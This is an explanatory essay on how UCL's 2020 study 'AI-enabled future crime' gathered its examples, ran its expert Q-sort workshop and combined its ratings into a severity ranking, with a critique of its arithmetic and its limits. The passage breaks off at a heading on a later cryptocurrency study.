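# How the 2020 study "AI-enabled future crime" was made: its scan, expert workshop, ratings and limits

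## Who made the study and how it collected its examples

*AI-enabled future crime* is a University College London (UCL) study of how criminals and terrorists might exploit artificial intelligence (AI). The journal Crime Science published it in August 2020. The authors wanted to catalogue the threats that could arise as AI became more powerful and more widely used, looking up to 15 years ahead, and to rank them by severity. They began with a loose search for examples and finished with a two-day workshop in February 2019, where 31 invited people from universities, companies, police forces and government sorted possible crimes by severity. The resulting list had about twenty crimes, with faked audio and video of real people at the top and the forgery of art and music at the bottom.

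Crime science is also the name of a field whose practitioners study how people commit crimes and how to make those crimes harder to commit. They mostly leave aside why some people become offenders. If car thefts rose, for example, a crime scientist would look at the cars' locks. The Dawes Centre for Future Crime is part of UCL's institute for the subject, which dates from 2001. A charitable trust was instrumental in setting up the centre, according to the Criminal Justice Alliance's *charitable trust funding in the justice sector*. Florence Greatrix writes in *AI enabled future crime*, a guest post for the Police Foundation, that the centre aims to identify how technological, social or environmental change might create opportunities for crime, and to research what to do about them. The centre paid for the AI study, helped to organise the workshop, and presented the work as the first in a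 series on emerging technologies.

### The four authors, and Shane Johnson

The paper's four authors are Matthew Caldwell, Jerone Andrews, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin. Andrews, Tanay and Griffin reviewed the literature and organised the workshop, which the authors also call a "sandpit", meaning a short residential meeting where people from different fields work on one problem. Griffin designed the analysis of the Q-sort, the workshop's method of ranking by sorting notes into a grid. Caldwell and Griffin wrote the paper. All four identified threats, ran the sandpit and collated the ratings.

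Shane Johnson was the director of the Dawes Centre. People sometimes credit him as an author of the study, but he was not one. He appears as director in University College London's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), where he said he wanted this kind of work because policymakers and others with the power to act need to hear about future threats before new "crime harvests" occur.

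The criminologist Ken Pease used that phrase in 1998 for a pattern that Gómez-Quintero, Johnson and colleagues describe in *A scoping study of crime facilitated by the metaverse*. A company launches a product without much thought for its misuse, and offenders find a weakness and exploit it until somebody fixes it. Gómez-Quintero and colleagues give the examples of vehicles in the 1990s, mobile phones in the 2000s and, more recently, cryptocurrencies. Bowers and Johnson, in *Facing the Future of Crime*, add that offenders move much faster than legislators. They give the example of smart speakers and smart doorbells, which collect sensitive data in people's homes and for which the British government introduced "secure by design" legislation only in 2023. Bowers and Johnson's list of crimes that generative AI might make possible includes five of the six crimes in the 2020 study's top group.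 This may partly explain how Johnson's name became attached to the study.

### What counted as a crime

Caldwell and colleagues interpreted AI-enabled crime broadly. They assumed that laws could adapt to new circumstances, so an act did not have to be illegal in 2019 to count. They also accepted several ways for AI to be involved. A criminal might use AI as a tool, say to fake a voice, or attack an AI system, for instance by making an airport scanner miss a weapon. Or the victim might only believe that AI was involved, as when a fraudster sells a worthless product by calling it AI. The workshop called this "AI snake oil", and it appears in the published ranking even though Caldwell and colleagues concede that it is arguably not a use of AI for crime. The ranking also includes manipulating search results and video recommendations, which is often legal.

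A decent argument for this breadth is that legislators can ban only what they know about, so the legal definition of crime excludes wholly new kinds of harm. Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues make this point in *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* (2026), a paper from the same centre with Johnson among its authors. They still use the legal definition, because they are writing for police forces that have to record offences under existing law, and because they think completely new types of crime are rare. In their view, most of what looks new is a new method for an old offence, such as stealing a car by intercepting the signal from its key fob. But they allow that other definitions may suit longer time horizons, and 15 years is a long horizon for AI.

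### The scan, step by step

Andrews, Tanay and Griffin collected examples of interactions between AI and crime, interpreting both terms broadly. They included cases that had already happened and cases that had only been predicted. Their sources were academic papers, news and current affairs, and fiction and popular culture.

Fiction differs from the study's other sources, and Caldwell and colleagues justify it only briefly, as a barometer of what people are currently anxious about. That is useful to know, but people's anxiety about a crime doesn't show how dangerous it is. If popular fears help to fill the list of candidates, and experts who follow the same news then rank the list, the rankings are likely to reflect some of that fear. The authors accept a version of this, writing that current events and public debate, including worries about electoral interference and disinformation, clearly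 shaped the workshop's discussions and rankings.

The next step was to sort the examples by the relationship between the AI and the crime. The authors used three categories, and a single example could belong to more than one:

- **Defeat to AI**, by which they mean that somebody beats an AI system, such as a thief who gets into a device secured by facial recognition.
- **AI to prevent crime**, such as software that spots fraudulent trades on a financial market.
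- **AI to commit crime**, such as blackmail with a "deepfake", a convincing fake video made with machine learning.

The authors collected examples of crime prevention as well as crime for their catalogue of threats. They do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that criminals will want to get around any system for catching them, and evasion of AI detection did become one of the ranked crimes.

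The authors then gave each example one or more of twelve tags for the technology or weakness involved: robotics, autonomous vehicles, automated software, biometrics, cryptography, anomaly detection, precognition, automated snooping, fake content, adversarial perturbations, "AI blowback" and "Computer Science not AI". An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a trained system's input, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the system give the wrong answer. Some of the tags are technologies, some are weaknesses, and one is apparently for cases that did not involve AI. The authors call the classes loose and never define "AI blowback".

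Face morphing illustrates how the scheme could have worked, though Caldwell and colleagues do not publish how they filed any particular case. A forger blends photographs of two people into one passport picture, and both people can then pass as its owner. The morph gets past a face-recognition system, so it would belong under "defeat to AI". If the forger used machine learning to make the picture, it would also belong under "AI to commit crime". "Biometrics" and "fake content" would be natural tags, as would "adversarial perturbations" if the forger had tuned the image to exploit a flaw in the recognition software. Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, who did the scan, had written a paper in 2019 on images that match several identities at once, so they were specialists in one of the crimes they were scanning for.

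Finally, the authors refined and merged their categories into the four themes of the workshop sessions (patterns and predictions; fake content; snooping, biometrics and beating AI; and autonomy). Autonomous vehicles, robotics and automated software presumably went into "autonomy", but it is less clear where cryptography and AI blowback went. The authors put the categorised examples into a PowerPoint deck, which they made available to the delegates.

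The groups at the workshop could add crimes to the organisers' list, and the paper doesn't mark which ones they added. The press release gives a slightly simpler account, in which the researchers compiled all 20 crimes from papers, news and fiction before the experts met.

### What a reader cannot check

Caldwell and colleagues do not report which databases they searched, what terms they used, or what rule they applied to keep or discard an example. They also do not say how many examples they collected, or what shares came from papers, news and fiction. They do not list the novels and films, although a few ideas from fiction appear in the text. The entry on "market bombing", for instance, takes its idea from Kholstomer, a fictional Cold War plot to crash the dollar by selling huge stocks of it at once. The paper's data availability statement reads "Not applicable".

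Later researchers at the same university searched the literature more systematically. Gómez-Quintero and colleagues contrast an ad hoc literature review with a systematic one, in which researchers state a search strategy that others can repeat and set clear rules for what to include. For their own scan of metaverse crime, they named the databases and the month of the search, and they note that a growing number of future-crime studies, including one on cryptocurrency, start this way. Such reviews also report how many entries they screened and kept. *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology*, which covers the possible criminal uses of engineered organisms, started with 794 entries, of which only 15 met all its criteria.

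Without such figures, nobody can repeat the AI scan or explain a gap in it. The published ranking has no separate entry for AI-generated sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults, though Hammocks and colleagues now use both as standard examples of how AI changes offending. Readers can't tell whether the scan found nothing on the subject, or whether the authors included what it found under "fake content" or set it aside. Nor can they tell whether fake content got its own workshop session because there were so many examples or because the organisers already thought it important.

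The scan would be a poor survey of the evidence on AI and crime, but it did not have to be a good one to get 31 people thinking. Its examples only had to be suggestive, because the delegates could discard them or give them low ratings.

 

Hammocks and colleagues write that horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change, rests on the assumption that change rarely comes without warning. These signs tend to appear first in fringe or scientific writing and reach mainstream sources later, so a scan confined to well-documented crimes would miss most of them.

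### Two earlier exercises

Caldwell and colleagues cite several earlier surveys of the subject, two of which are useful for comparison. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) also started from a two-day workshop, held in Oxford in February 2017. It covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. Brundage, Avin and colleagues defined malicious use loosely as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Like Caldwell and colleagues, they did not limit themselves to the criminal law, but they required intent and excluded indirect harms such as mass unemployment.

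The Oxford participants heard presentations on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then broke into groups to discuss scenarios and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage and Avin's team drafted a report from the notes and further research, and circulated it to the attendees and other experts. They organised the threats into digital, physical and political security and made four recommendations, including that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. The UCL authors said they did not aim to develop countermeasures, though their delegates discussed defences when judging how hard a crime would be to stop.

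King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, systematically analysed the academic literature and held no workshop. Their method is close to the opposite of the UCL scan. In October 2017 they searched five databases. A general search for AI and crime mostly returned work on crime prevention, so they took the areas of crime from Archbold, the standard handbook for UK criminal lawyers, and searched for each area separately with a query printed in the article. They kept material on acts that were plausible with existing AI, needed AI as an essential factor, and were already crimes under domestic law. They disregarded speculation without scientific or empirical support. Then they went through the remaining articles passage by passage, noting the area of crime, the threat and any proposed solution.

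Several of the UCL crimes would probably not pass those filters, because AI snake oil does not need any AI and gaming a recommendation algorithm is often not an offence. The search would also have excluded fiction.

The strict search also found little. For offences against the person, King and colleagues took the first 50 results from Google Scholar, their fixed limit, and the other four databases together supplied four more. Nine areas of crime, including motor vehicle offences, produced no significant results in any database. The UCL delegates later put driverless vehicles as weapons in their top group. This suggests that a scan of the academic literature alone would have given them little to discuss in early 2019, though it doesn't show that they were right.

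Caldwell and colleagues regard such exercises as complementary because, in their view, speculation about the future cannot yield a single correct set of answers. Neither earlier team had scored the threats against one another, and the UCL authors needed a workshop to do that.

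## The two-day workshop of February 2019

Caldwell and colleagues invited the 31 delegates for their interest and expertise in the workshop's theme, "AI & Future Crime". Some came from policing, defence or retail, so University College London's press release is not quite right to describe the delegates as people with expertise in AI. The organisers wanted them to learn from each other as well as rate crimes.

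### Who attended

Fourteen delegates were academics in security and crime science, computer science or public policy, from UCL, Bristol and Sheffield. Ten came from the public sector. Their employers included the Home Office, the College of Policing (the professional body for police in England and Wales), the National Crime Agency (which pursues organised crime), the National Cyber Security Centre, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (a research arm of the Ministry of Defence). The remaining seven worked in AI technology, finance and retail. Caldwell and colleagues name three organisations from this group, which are iProov (which sells face-verification software), Synerise (a Polish AI company) and the British Retail Consortium (a trade association). Most delegates worked in the UK, but three of those from the private sector came from Poland.

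Caldwell and colleagues name only some of the organisations, so the full list may differ, but they mention no victims' groups, former offenders, defence lawyers, civil liberties organisations or social media companies. Some of these would have had useful things to add. A charity for stalking victims might have disputed the delegates' low harm rating for AI-assisted stalking, and a former fraudster would know more than most academics about which frauds are profitable.

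### Briefings and groups

The workshop had five sessions. In the first, the organisers briefed the delegates on progress in AI and explained what the workshop would involve. The other four each covered one theme: predictions, fake content, snooping and biometrics, or autonomy. Each themed session opened with a briefing on the state of the technology, with examples of possible crimes from the organisers' scan and discussions. The delegates then split into small groups to rate crimes on that theme. Some delegates also gave presentations, but Caldwell and colleagues do not report who spoke or about what.

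The organisers formed six groups of four to six people, mixing academia, government and industry in each. On average, a group would have had two or three academics, one or two people from the public sector and one from a company. It might have had only one member who knew about banking, for example, or none. The groups worked independently. The organisers' examples of crimes came with a briefing and slides, but only the proposer was there to explain a crime that a group added to the list.

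### What the groups had to judge

During the literature review, the organisers had settled on four dimensions of severity:

- **Harm** is damage to victims, to society or to both, and it includes terror. One person's financial loss would count, and so would a loss of trust in public institutions.
- **Criminal profit** is how far the criminals get what they wanted, which might be money, terror, harm or damage to somebody's reputation.
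- **Achievability** is how feasible the crime is, given the state of the technology, its availability, and the difficulty of collecting the data or doing the engineering. One test question was whether the crime depended on very expensive hardware or on classified information.
- **Defeatability** is how hard it is to prevent or detect the crime, or to make it unprofitable. The organisers asked whether a company such as Google could block the crime unobtrusively, or whether every computer user in the world would need a biometric scanner. Despite the name, a crime that is hard to defeat gets a high rating.

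A crime's harm can differ from its profit. For example, a criminal who wants only money might also destroy somebody's reputation. In terrorism, however, harm and profit are almost the same, because terror appears in both definitions. A successful attack therefore rates highly on both more or less automatically. Caldwell and colleagues later conceded that the profit and harm of a large terrorist attack are not really comparable with those of embezzlement.

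The organisers told the groups to rate each dimension separately, and to judge harm as if the crime had succeeded. A group that thought an AI-driven attack on the financial markets would be disastrous but nearly impossible to carry out should therefore rate it high for harm and low for achievability, as the delegates did for "market bombing". If the group also lowered the harm rating because the attack would probably never happen, it would count its doubts twice.

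The delegates don't seem to have kept the ratings separate every time, though. Caldwell and colleagues attribute the low harm and profit ratings for evading AI detection partly to the vagueness of the crime and partly, it appears, to the delegates' doubts that anybody could do it, which belonged under the achievability rating.

The definition of harm also left open whether to count the damage to each victim or the total. AI-assisted stalking got a low rating for harm because each case has a single victim, even though Caldwell and colleagues accept that such crimes are extremely damaging. A group that judged harm per victim could reasonably have rated it near the top.

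### The grid and the sticky notes

Each group had a grid for each dimension, with 16 squares in seven columns that were 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 squares high. Crimes were ranked from the least bad on the left to the worst on the right. Each crime had a sticky note with a short label, such as "AI snake oil", which filled one 10-centimetre square. The delegates filled the empty grids gradually, and the organisers encouraged them to rearrange the notes as new crimes came up.

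Caldwell and colleagues did not publish any group's grid, and their illustration of one uses made-up scores, so this example is invented. A group of five is rating harm. It has already put "market bombing" in the single square on the far right, and "data poisoning" and "online eviction" in the two squares of the next column. After the briefing on fake content, the group gets a note for "audio/video impersonation". The delegate from retail thinks of small frauds against shoppers and would put the note in the middle. A police delegate replies that juries might stop believing genuine video evidence, and persuades the others that this would be worse than a market crash. The group puts impersonation in the far-right square and moves market bombing one column to the left. Both squares there are full, so the group moves online eviction, which it judges less harmful than market bombing and data poisoning,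 into the column of three. It then repeats the process on the achievability grid with another note for impersonation.

Every placement therefore compares one crime with the others. *Is the coastal future green, grey or hybrid*, a study of British views on flood defence, used a similar grid and points out that its values are relative, so a negative score need not mean that somebody fully disagrees with a statement. Likewise, delegates could place a terrible crime at the left of the harm grid if they thought the others were worse. A group that considered five crimes equally catastrophic could still put only one of them in the last column.

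The grid was also slightly too small for all the crimes. Caldwell and colleagues published ratings for 18 kinds, even after merging similar ones. A group could not have placed all 18 if it used one set of grids throughout, as their description suggests, and kept to one note per square. They do not report which crimes each group left out.

Caldwell and colleagues argue that a Q-sort is easier, quicker and more effective than a strict ranking, because people concentrate on the extremes. On the grid, the four crimes in the middle column tie, whereas in a strict ranking a group would have to argue over which crime came eighth and which ninth, and those judgements are not very reliable.

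The saving may have been modest with so few crimes. The University of Udine's short guide *Q-Sort* recommends the technique for 60 to 90 items and suggests other methods for fewer than 40. But each group had to fill four grids and revise them repeatedly, and delegates told the organisers that the method helped.

### What the Q-sort was designed for

The psychologist William Stephenson proposed the idea behind the Q-sort in a letter to the journal *Nature*, written from University College's own psychological laboratory. *Technique of Factor Analysis* (Stephenson, 1935) described a way to invert a standard statistical method. Factor analysts usually gave several tests to a group of people and looked at which tests' scores rose and fell together. Stephenson suggested comparing people instead, by asking several of them to rate a set of things, such as essays or pictures, and looking at whose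 ratings rose and fell together.

In Q methodology, each person ranks a set of statements from "most agree" to "most disagree" according to their own point of view, so there is no right or wrong answer. The researcher then calculates how similar each pair of rankings is (Brown, 1993, *A Primer on Q Methodology*).

Brown's worked example uses 20 statements about Q methodology itself, scored from −3 to +3. Brown sorted them first from personal conviction. Then Brown simulated the ranking of "Professor Follet", a pseudonym for a real contributor to an online discussion of the method, from what that person had written there. For each statement, Brown took the difference between the two scores and squared it, and these squares added up to 220. The squares of all the scores in both rankings added up to 132. The correlation is then

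1 − 220/132 = −0.67.

Identical rankings would give +1 and exactly opposite ones −1, so Brown and "Follet" disagree strongly. Brown compared every pair among ten rankings in the same way, then used factor analysis to find groups of people who see the subject similarly.

Caldwell and colleagues wanted a group judgement, so they used what they call a simplified form of Q-sorting, which kept the sorting but left out the comparison of individuals. A full Q study would have needed a separate ranking from each of the 31 delegates, and might have shown, for example, whether police officers and computer scientists saw the threats differently. The workshop's method is closer to the Group Priority Sort, which AEA365, a blog for professional evaluators, recommends for choosing what to measure in an evaluation. In that method too, small mixed groups sort cards by importance and have to reach a consensus.

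Brown complains that academic psychologists adopted the sorting but ignored the theory behind it. This is a weak objection to the workshop because Caldwell and colleagues never claimed to be studying viewpoints. However, the long use of Q-sorts in psychology is no evidence that the delegates judged the threats correctly, since people who sincerely rank their own opinions can't be mistaken, but the delegates could be wrong about whether a crime was achievable.

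### Discussion, briefings and news

Discussion made sense for this subject, because few people know much about both machine learning and organised crime. Caldwell and colleagues write that the groups had enough time to discuss each crime and hear everyone's perspective. But *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of threats to New Zealand's bays, warns that group members may suppress their doubts to avoid conflict, and that dominant personalities can steer the rest. The researchers found little sign that these problems had dominated their own experts' judgements, and discussion cleared up misunderstandings about the questions.

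One precaution is to have people score alone before they talk. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants scored a list of emerging issues privately and anonymously, discussed them, and then scored them again. The researchers did not ask for consensus, to keep peer pressure from distorting individual judgements. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test of the same procedure on questions about natural resources. After discussion, participants changed an average of only three of their 13 best estimates, and where they did, their accuracy improved on two thirds of the questions.

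Caldwell and colleagues report no private scores from before the discussions, so nobody can tell how often delegates were persuaded and how often they just gave way. They also do not mention asking delegates for their personal views rather than their employers', as the researchers did in the flood-defence study. That might have been worth doing, since the delegates included officials from the Home Office and the National Crime Agency.

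Because the six groups worked independently, averaging their ratings would dilute the effect of a forceful delegate who swayed one group. But all six heard the same briefings, and averaging cannot remove a shared influence. In the published version of the briefing, Caldwell and colleagues explain that AI is better suited to bank fraud than to a pub brawl, and that criminals can copy, share and sell digital techniques. The delegates later gave most of their highest ratings to crimes that could operate at scale or affect society broadly, and a low one to burglar bots, small robots that slip through letterboxes. The emphasis on scale is sensible, and the delegates may well have held that view already. Their views could also have shaped the published briefing, because Caldwell and colleagues already knew them when they condensed several briefings into one for the paper.

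Caldwell and colleagues kept no systematic record of the discussions, so their account of what delegates thought relies on the organising team's impressions. A record of the delegates' reasons would make the workshop's results easier to judge. In *Human-Centred Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in the Care of Older Adults* (2025), a full Q study, each caregiver wrote down why they had chosen their highest and lowest statements, and the researchers went through the answers with them.

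This also makes the effect of the news hard to measure. Caldwell and colleagues write that a story which broke during the workshop underlined how achievable AI-written fake news was. They cite Hern's *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release* (2019), which appeared in the Guardian on 14 February, so the workshop probably included that day. It described GPT-2, a language model that the AI company OpenAI had announced the same day. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it was concerned that people could misuse the full model, for example to generate misleading news articles.

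This was evidence of achievability, because the groups had to consider whether the technology was ready, and OpenAI had just shown that much of it was. But the delegates had very little time to examine the claim, and OpenAI had chosen the published samples by hand. The company reported that a good sample usually took a few tries, and that only about half were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit.

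A headline about a program too dangerous to release could also have raised the ratings for harm, although the announcement was much weaker evidence about harm. Caldwell and colleagues do not report whether any group moved its notes after the news. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", according to Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019). Nine months is a short time, though, and a crime can be achievable before many criminals try it.

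A second news story came up in connection with AI-assisted stalking. It was about Absher, a Saudi government app that let men supervise their wives' travel. Laursen (2019), in *Facilitating Saudi Patriarchy*, reported on 13 February that Apple and Google were being criticized for carrying it in their app stores. The delegates still rated the harm of stalking low, so a prominent story did not automatically raise a crime's ranking.

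However, Absher fits poorly with the reason for that rating, that stalking could not meaningfully operate at scale. Kentucky Kernel's *Google and Apple must drop Absher from stores* (2019), quoting the New York Times, explains that every Saudi woman had a male guardian whose permission she needed to get a passport. Each guardian controlled only his own relatives, but the same app was available to guardians across the country.

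## From sorted notes to a published ranking

By the end of the workshop, the six groups had sorted crimes by harm, criminal profit, achievability and defeatability, using a separate grid for each. Caldwell and colleagues then produced the overall severity ranking themselves, using a spreadsheet of the grids and their own formula. They do not describe any session in which delegates ranked the crimes by overall severity.

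### From columns to standardised scores

First, the authors gave each sticky note the score of its column, from −3 on the far left, through 0 in the middle, to +3 on the far right.

They then merged crimes they considered close enough to treat as one, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and recorded the mean score. They did this both within a grid and across different groups' grids. The delegates therefore did not choose the final categories, and some published ratings are averages of notes with different labels.

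The authors then averaged the scores across the groups. They also reported the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the groups' scores, to show how far the groups agreed. They write that they had too little data to analyse the differences between groups in any detail.

Finally, they standardised the averages within each dimension, so that each dimension had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean.) The calculation is

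standardised score = (crime's average − mean of all crimes) / standard deviation of all crimes.

In an invented example, one group put drone swarms at +2 for harm and attack drones at 0, so the merged crime gets +1 from that group. If the other five groups gave it 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3, its average is 9/6 = 1.5. If the harm averages of all the crimes have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, its standardised score is (1.5 − 0.1)/0.7 = 2.0. A score of 2.0 means that the crime was rated two standard deviations more harmful than the average crime on the list.

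### The combined severity score

Each crime now had four standardised scores, and the authors combined them as follows:

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum represents the likelihood that someone could carry out the crime successfully, and the second represents its negative impact. The authors took the smaller of the two to pick out crimes that were both likely and damaging.

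Two invented crimes show the effect:

| | Achievability | Defeatability | Harm | Profit | First sum | Second sum | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Crime B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each crime's four scores add up to 2.0, so a plain total would rank them equally. But Crime A is easy to commit, hard to stop and not very damaging, a bit like spam, so ranking by the minimum puts it below Crime B.

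Risk analysts often multiply likelihood by impact instead. Using the minimum avoids a problem that multiplication would cause with standardised scores, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If the scores were multiplied, a crime with sums of −2 and −2 would get 4, the same as a crime with +2 and +2.

The larger sum has no effect on the result, a drawback that Caldwell and colleagues do not discuss. Two crimes with a likelihood of 0.5 tie even if one has an impact of 0.5 and the other an impact of 4.0. Anyone who worries mainly about rare catastrophes would reject that tie.

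To avoid suggesting more precision than they had, the authors then sorted the crimes into eight levels that had to form a rough bell curve, with few crimes at the extremes and more in the middle. Crimes on the same level are tied. Because the crimes had to fit this shape, the difference in severity may vary from one level to the next.

### How a high rating can make up for a low one

The minimum is taken only between the two sums, so a high score can still offset a low one within each sum, as it did for driverless vehicles used as weapons. The delegates rated these attacks as highly achievable and harmful, and as moderately profitable if terror is the goal. They also thought the attacks would be fairly easy to defeat with the barriers and traffic restrictions that already protect people from vehicles with drivers. With hypothetical scores of 1.5 for achievability and −0.5 for defeatability,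 the sum would be 1.0, the same as if both scores were 0.5.

Letting the two ratings partly cancel seems defensible because barriers protect some streets and not others. If barriers stopped every attack, it would not matter how easily a terrorist could take control of a car, yet being achievable would still raise the crime's ranking. A stricter rule would give a different list.

Driverless vehicles would fall well down the ranking if each crime were ranked by the lowest of its four scores. Only two of the six crimes in the top group, impersonation and tailored phishing, clearly rated above average on every dimension.

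### The ranking

Caldwell and colleagues describe the crimes in three broad groups:

- **High concern:** audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-authored fake news.
- **Medium concern:** military robots; AI snake oil; data poisoning (tampering with the data from which a system learns); learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; online eviction (shutting people out of essential online services); tricking face recognition; market bombing.
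- **Low concern:** bias exploitation (gaming search results or recommendations); burglar bots; evading AI detection; AI-authored fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forgery of art or music.

Impersonation came first overall and forgery last. Between them, the ratings combined in quite different ways.

Tailored phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write each target a convincing personal message, reached the top group although the delegates rated its harm only slightly above average. They thought it was profitable, achievable and hard to stop.

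Large-scale blackmail was placed in the top group because it rated high for profit and for difficulty to defeat. It could pay well even if few victims gave in, and it would be hard to defeat because victims are reluctant to come forward. Its harm was rated only average, because it mostly affects individuals. Its achievability was rated relatively low, because the blackmailer needs a lot of data and has to coordinate several AI techniques.

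The combined score is a minimum, so it can never exceed the sum of harm and profit. AI-assisted stalking's low harm rating therefore limited its score, however easy the stalking is. The delegates rated market bombing high for harm and profit, but a low achievability rating limited its score. They rated it low because it is extremely hard to simulate a market accurately and very expensive to trade on the necessary scale.

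### The chart of harm and defeatability

The authors also plotted how hard each crime is to defeat against how harmful it is, with error bars showing the interquartile range between groups. Most of the crimes of highest concern are in the upper right, meaning they are very harmful and hard to defeat. Crimes in the lower left are easier to defeat and relatively harmless. Judging by the ratings in the text, burglar bots belong there, since a cage behind the letterbox would stop them.

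Caldwell and colleagues suggest using the chart to decide where to spend money and effort. They think the most promising targets are probably in the lower right, where crimes are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat. Driverless vehicles and attack drones fit that description. A crime can therefore rank high partly because it is hard to stop, and be a poor candidate for spending for the same reason.

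This is a reasonable starting point for a budget, but it leaves out things a government would need to know, which the authors do not discuss. The chart does not show achievability, so an official who used it alone might pay for defences against a crime that nobody can yet commit. A low defeatability rating also does not show how much good more money would do. The delegates thought driverless attacks easy to defeat partly because suitable barriers already existed, and extra spending may achieve little in a city that has already installed them. Research money might be better spent on a crime in the upper right of the chart, because nobody has a good defence against it.

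### Eighteen crimes or twenty?

The paper's abstract refers to 18 categories of threat, and its account of the analysis ends with 18 crimes, each with four ratings. But the text describes 20 crimes, six of high concern, eight of medium and six of low. In describing the analysis, Caldwell and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Both numbers appear in accounts of the study. University College London's press release and Greatrix give 20 crimes, while Wells, in *2035's biggest A.I. threat is already here*, and Vice's *Experts Ranked AI-Enabled Future Crimes, From the Most Threatening to the Least* give 18. The authors described 20 crimes but reported ratings for only 18 categories.

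Neither number fits the 16-square grid. If groups left crimes out, some averages come from fewer than six groups, and a crime that only one group thought of might have only one rating. Caldwell and colleagues do not report how many groups rated each crime.

### How the press release simplified the method

The six groups compared the crimes on one dimension at a time, and the overall order depended on how the authors combined the results. According to the press release, 31 experts gathered for two days of discussions and ranked the crimes by severity. The release lists the four considerations behind the ranking but does not mention the groups, the sorting or the formula, so a reader could easily conclude that 31 people had each named deepfakes as the most serious threat.

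Some journalists simplified the results further. Wells wrote that sorting the scores gave the "overall most harmful attacks", but harm was only one of the four dimensions. Blackmail reached the top group with an average harm rating. Vice listed military robots among the top threats, but Caldwell and colleagues placed them in the medium group.

### What the authors concede

Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge uncertainty about the definitions of both the crimes and the dimensions, and that people could interpret the dimensions differently in different contexts.

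They also admit that the crimes varied a lot in scale and specificity, which made them hard to compare. A burglar bot is a gadget with one purpose, while "disrupting AI-controlled systems" covers power failures, gridlocked traffic and the breakdown of food supplies. The authors say the coarse columns of the Q-sort reduced this problem to some extent. The columns helped with small differences, since a group did not have to decide whether one crime was 5% worse than another. They helped less with breadth, because a group that judges a broad category by its worst example will move it several columns to the right.

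Better preparation would not have removed the difficulty entirely. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* surveyed 92 experts using crime types developed with expert focus groups. It still concedes that its definitions will always be contestable, and a few respondents commented that the category for cashing out and money laundering was unclear.

Caldwell and colleagues write that it was unclear how to weight the four dimensions in the formula, and that readers should take their approach as "only broadly indicative". They still believe the process gives a worthwhile view of the relative severity of plausible threats and can help inform policy.

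### Further problems with the arithmetic

Caldwell and colleagues do not raise the objections that follow, or mention them only in passing. They come from working through the calculation.

Although 31 people took part, each crime had at most six scores on each dimension, one from each group. That is a small sample, even if a judgement that five people have argued over may well be better than one person's guess. If a single group moved a note by three columns, the average would change by half a column. The interquartile range can hide that kind of disagreement. Suppose six groups give a crime −1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 1.0, and the middle half runs from 0 to 2. If the most sceptical group had chosen −3 instead, the average would drop to about 0.7, but the interquartile range would stay the same.

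The scores are also relative, because the grid allowed only comparisons between crimes, and standardising then set the average crime to 0 however dangerous it was. The ranking could look the same whether the crimes were all trivial or all catastrophic. If the organisers had used a bigger grid and added ten harmless pranks, stalking would have moved to the right without being any more dangerous.

Standardising can also amplify noise. A full grid has a standard deviation of about 1.58. If all six groups agreed perfectly about harm, their averages would keep that spread. If they placed their notes for profit at random, high and low scores would mostly cancel, and the spread of the averages would shrink to about 1.58/√6 = 0.65. The study's method would rescale both spreads to 1, so a difference of one column between two crimes' averages would become about 0.6 on harm and about 1.5 on profit.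 The real groups were surely between these extremes, but the method would tend to stretch scores most on the dimensions where the groups disagreed most.

Equal weights are also a choice, and the weight on profit is the hardest to justify. A criminal's gain is a reason to attempt a crime, so it arguably belongs with likelihood. The authors counted it as part of the impact, with the same weight as harm to victims. If they had measured impact by harm alone, large-scale blackmail could not have scored much above 0, and phishing could have scored only slightly higher.

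Terrorism can also score higher because terror counts as both harm and profit, so it can be added twice to the same sum. A fraud that ruins its victims but earns the fraudster little scores high only on harm. The delegates seem to have limited this double counting for driverless vehicles, since they rated the harm high but the profit only moderate.

These problems matter much less at the two ends of the ranking. Impersonation scored highly on all four dimensions, so it would stay near the top under almost any sensible weighting. Forgery rated poorly for both harm and likelihood of success, and would stay near the bottom. The order in between could change much more easily. Fake news, for example, rated above average for harm, achievability and defeatability but below average for profit, so its place in the top group depends partly on how much profit should count.

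## What later studies and events show about the method

In June 2019, four months after the AI workshop, the Dawes Centre held another sandpit, this time on cryptocurrency fraud. The 27 participants came from banks, technology companies, police forces, financial intelligence units and universities. *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* (Trozze, Kamps and colleagues, 2022), which Shane Johnson co-wrote, reports the results. The organisers asked the same four questions, about harm, profit, feasibility and defeatability, but collected the answers very differently. The paper does not cite the AI study, which was still unpublished when the sandpit took place, so the differences were not a response to it.

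### Individual ratings of cryptocurrency fraud

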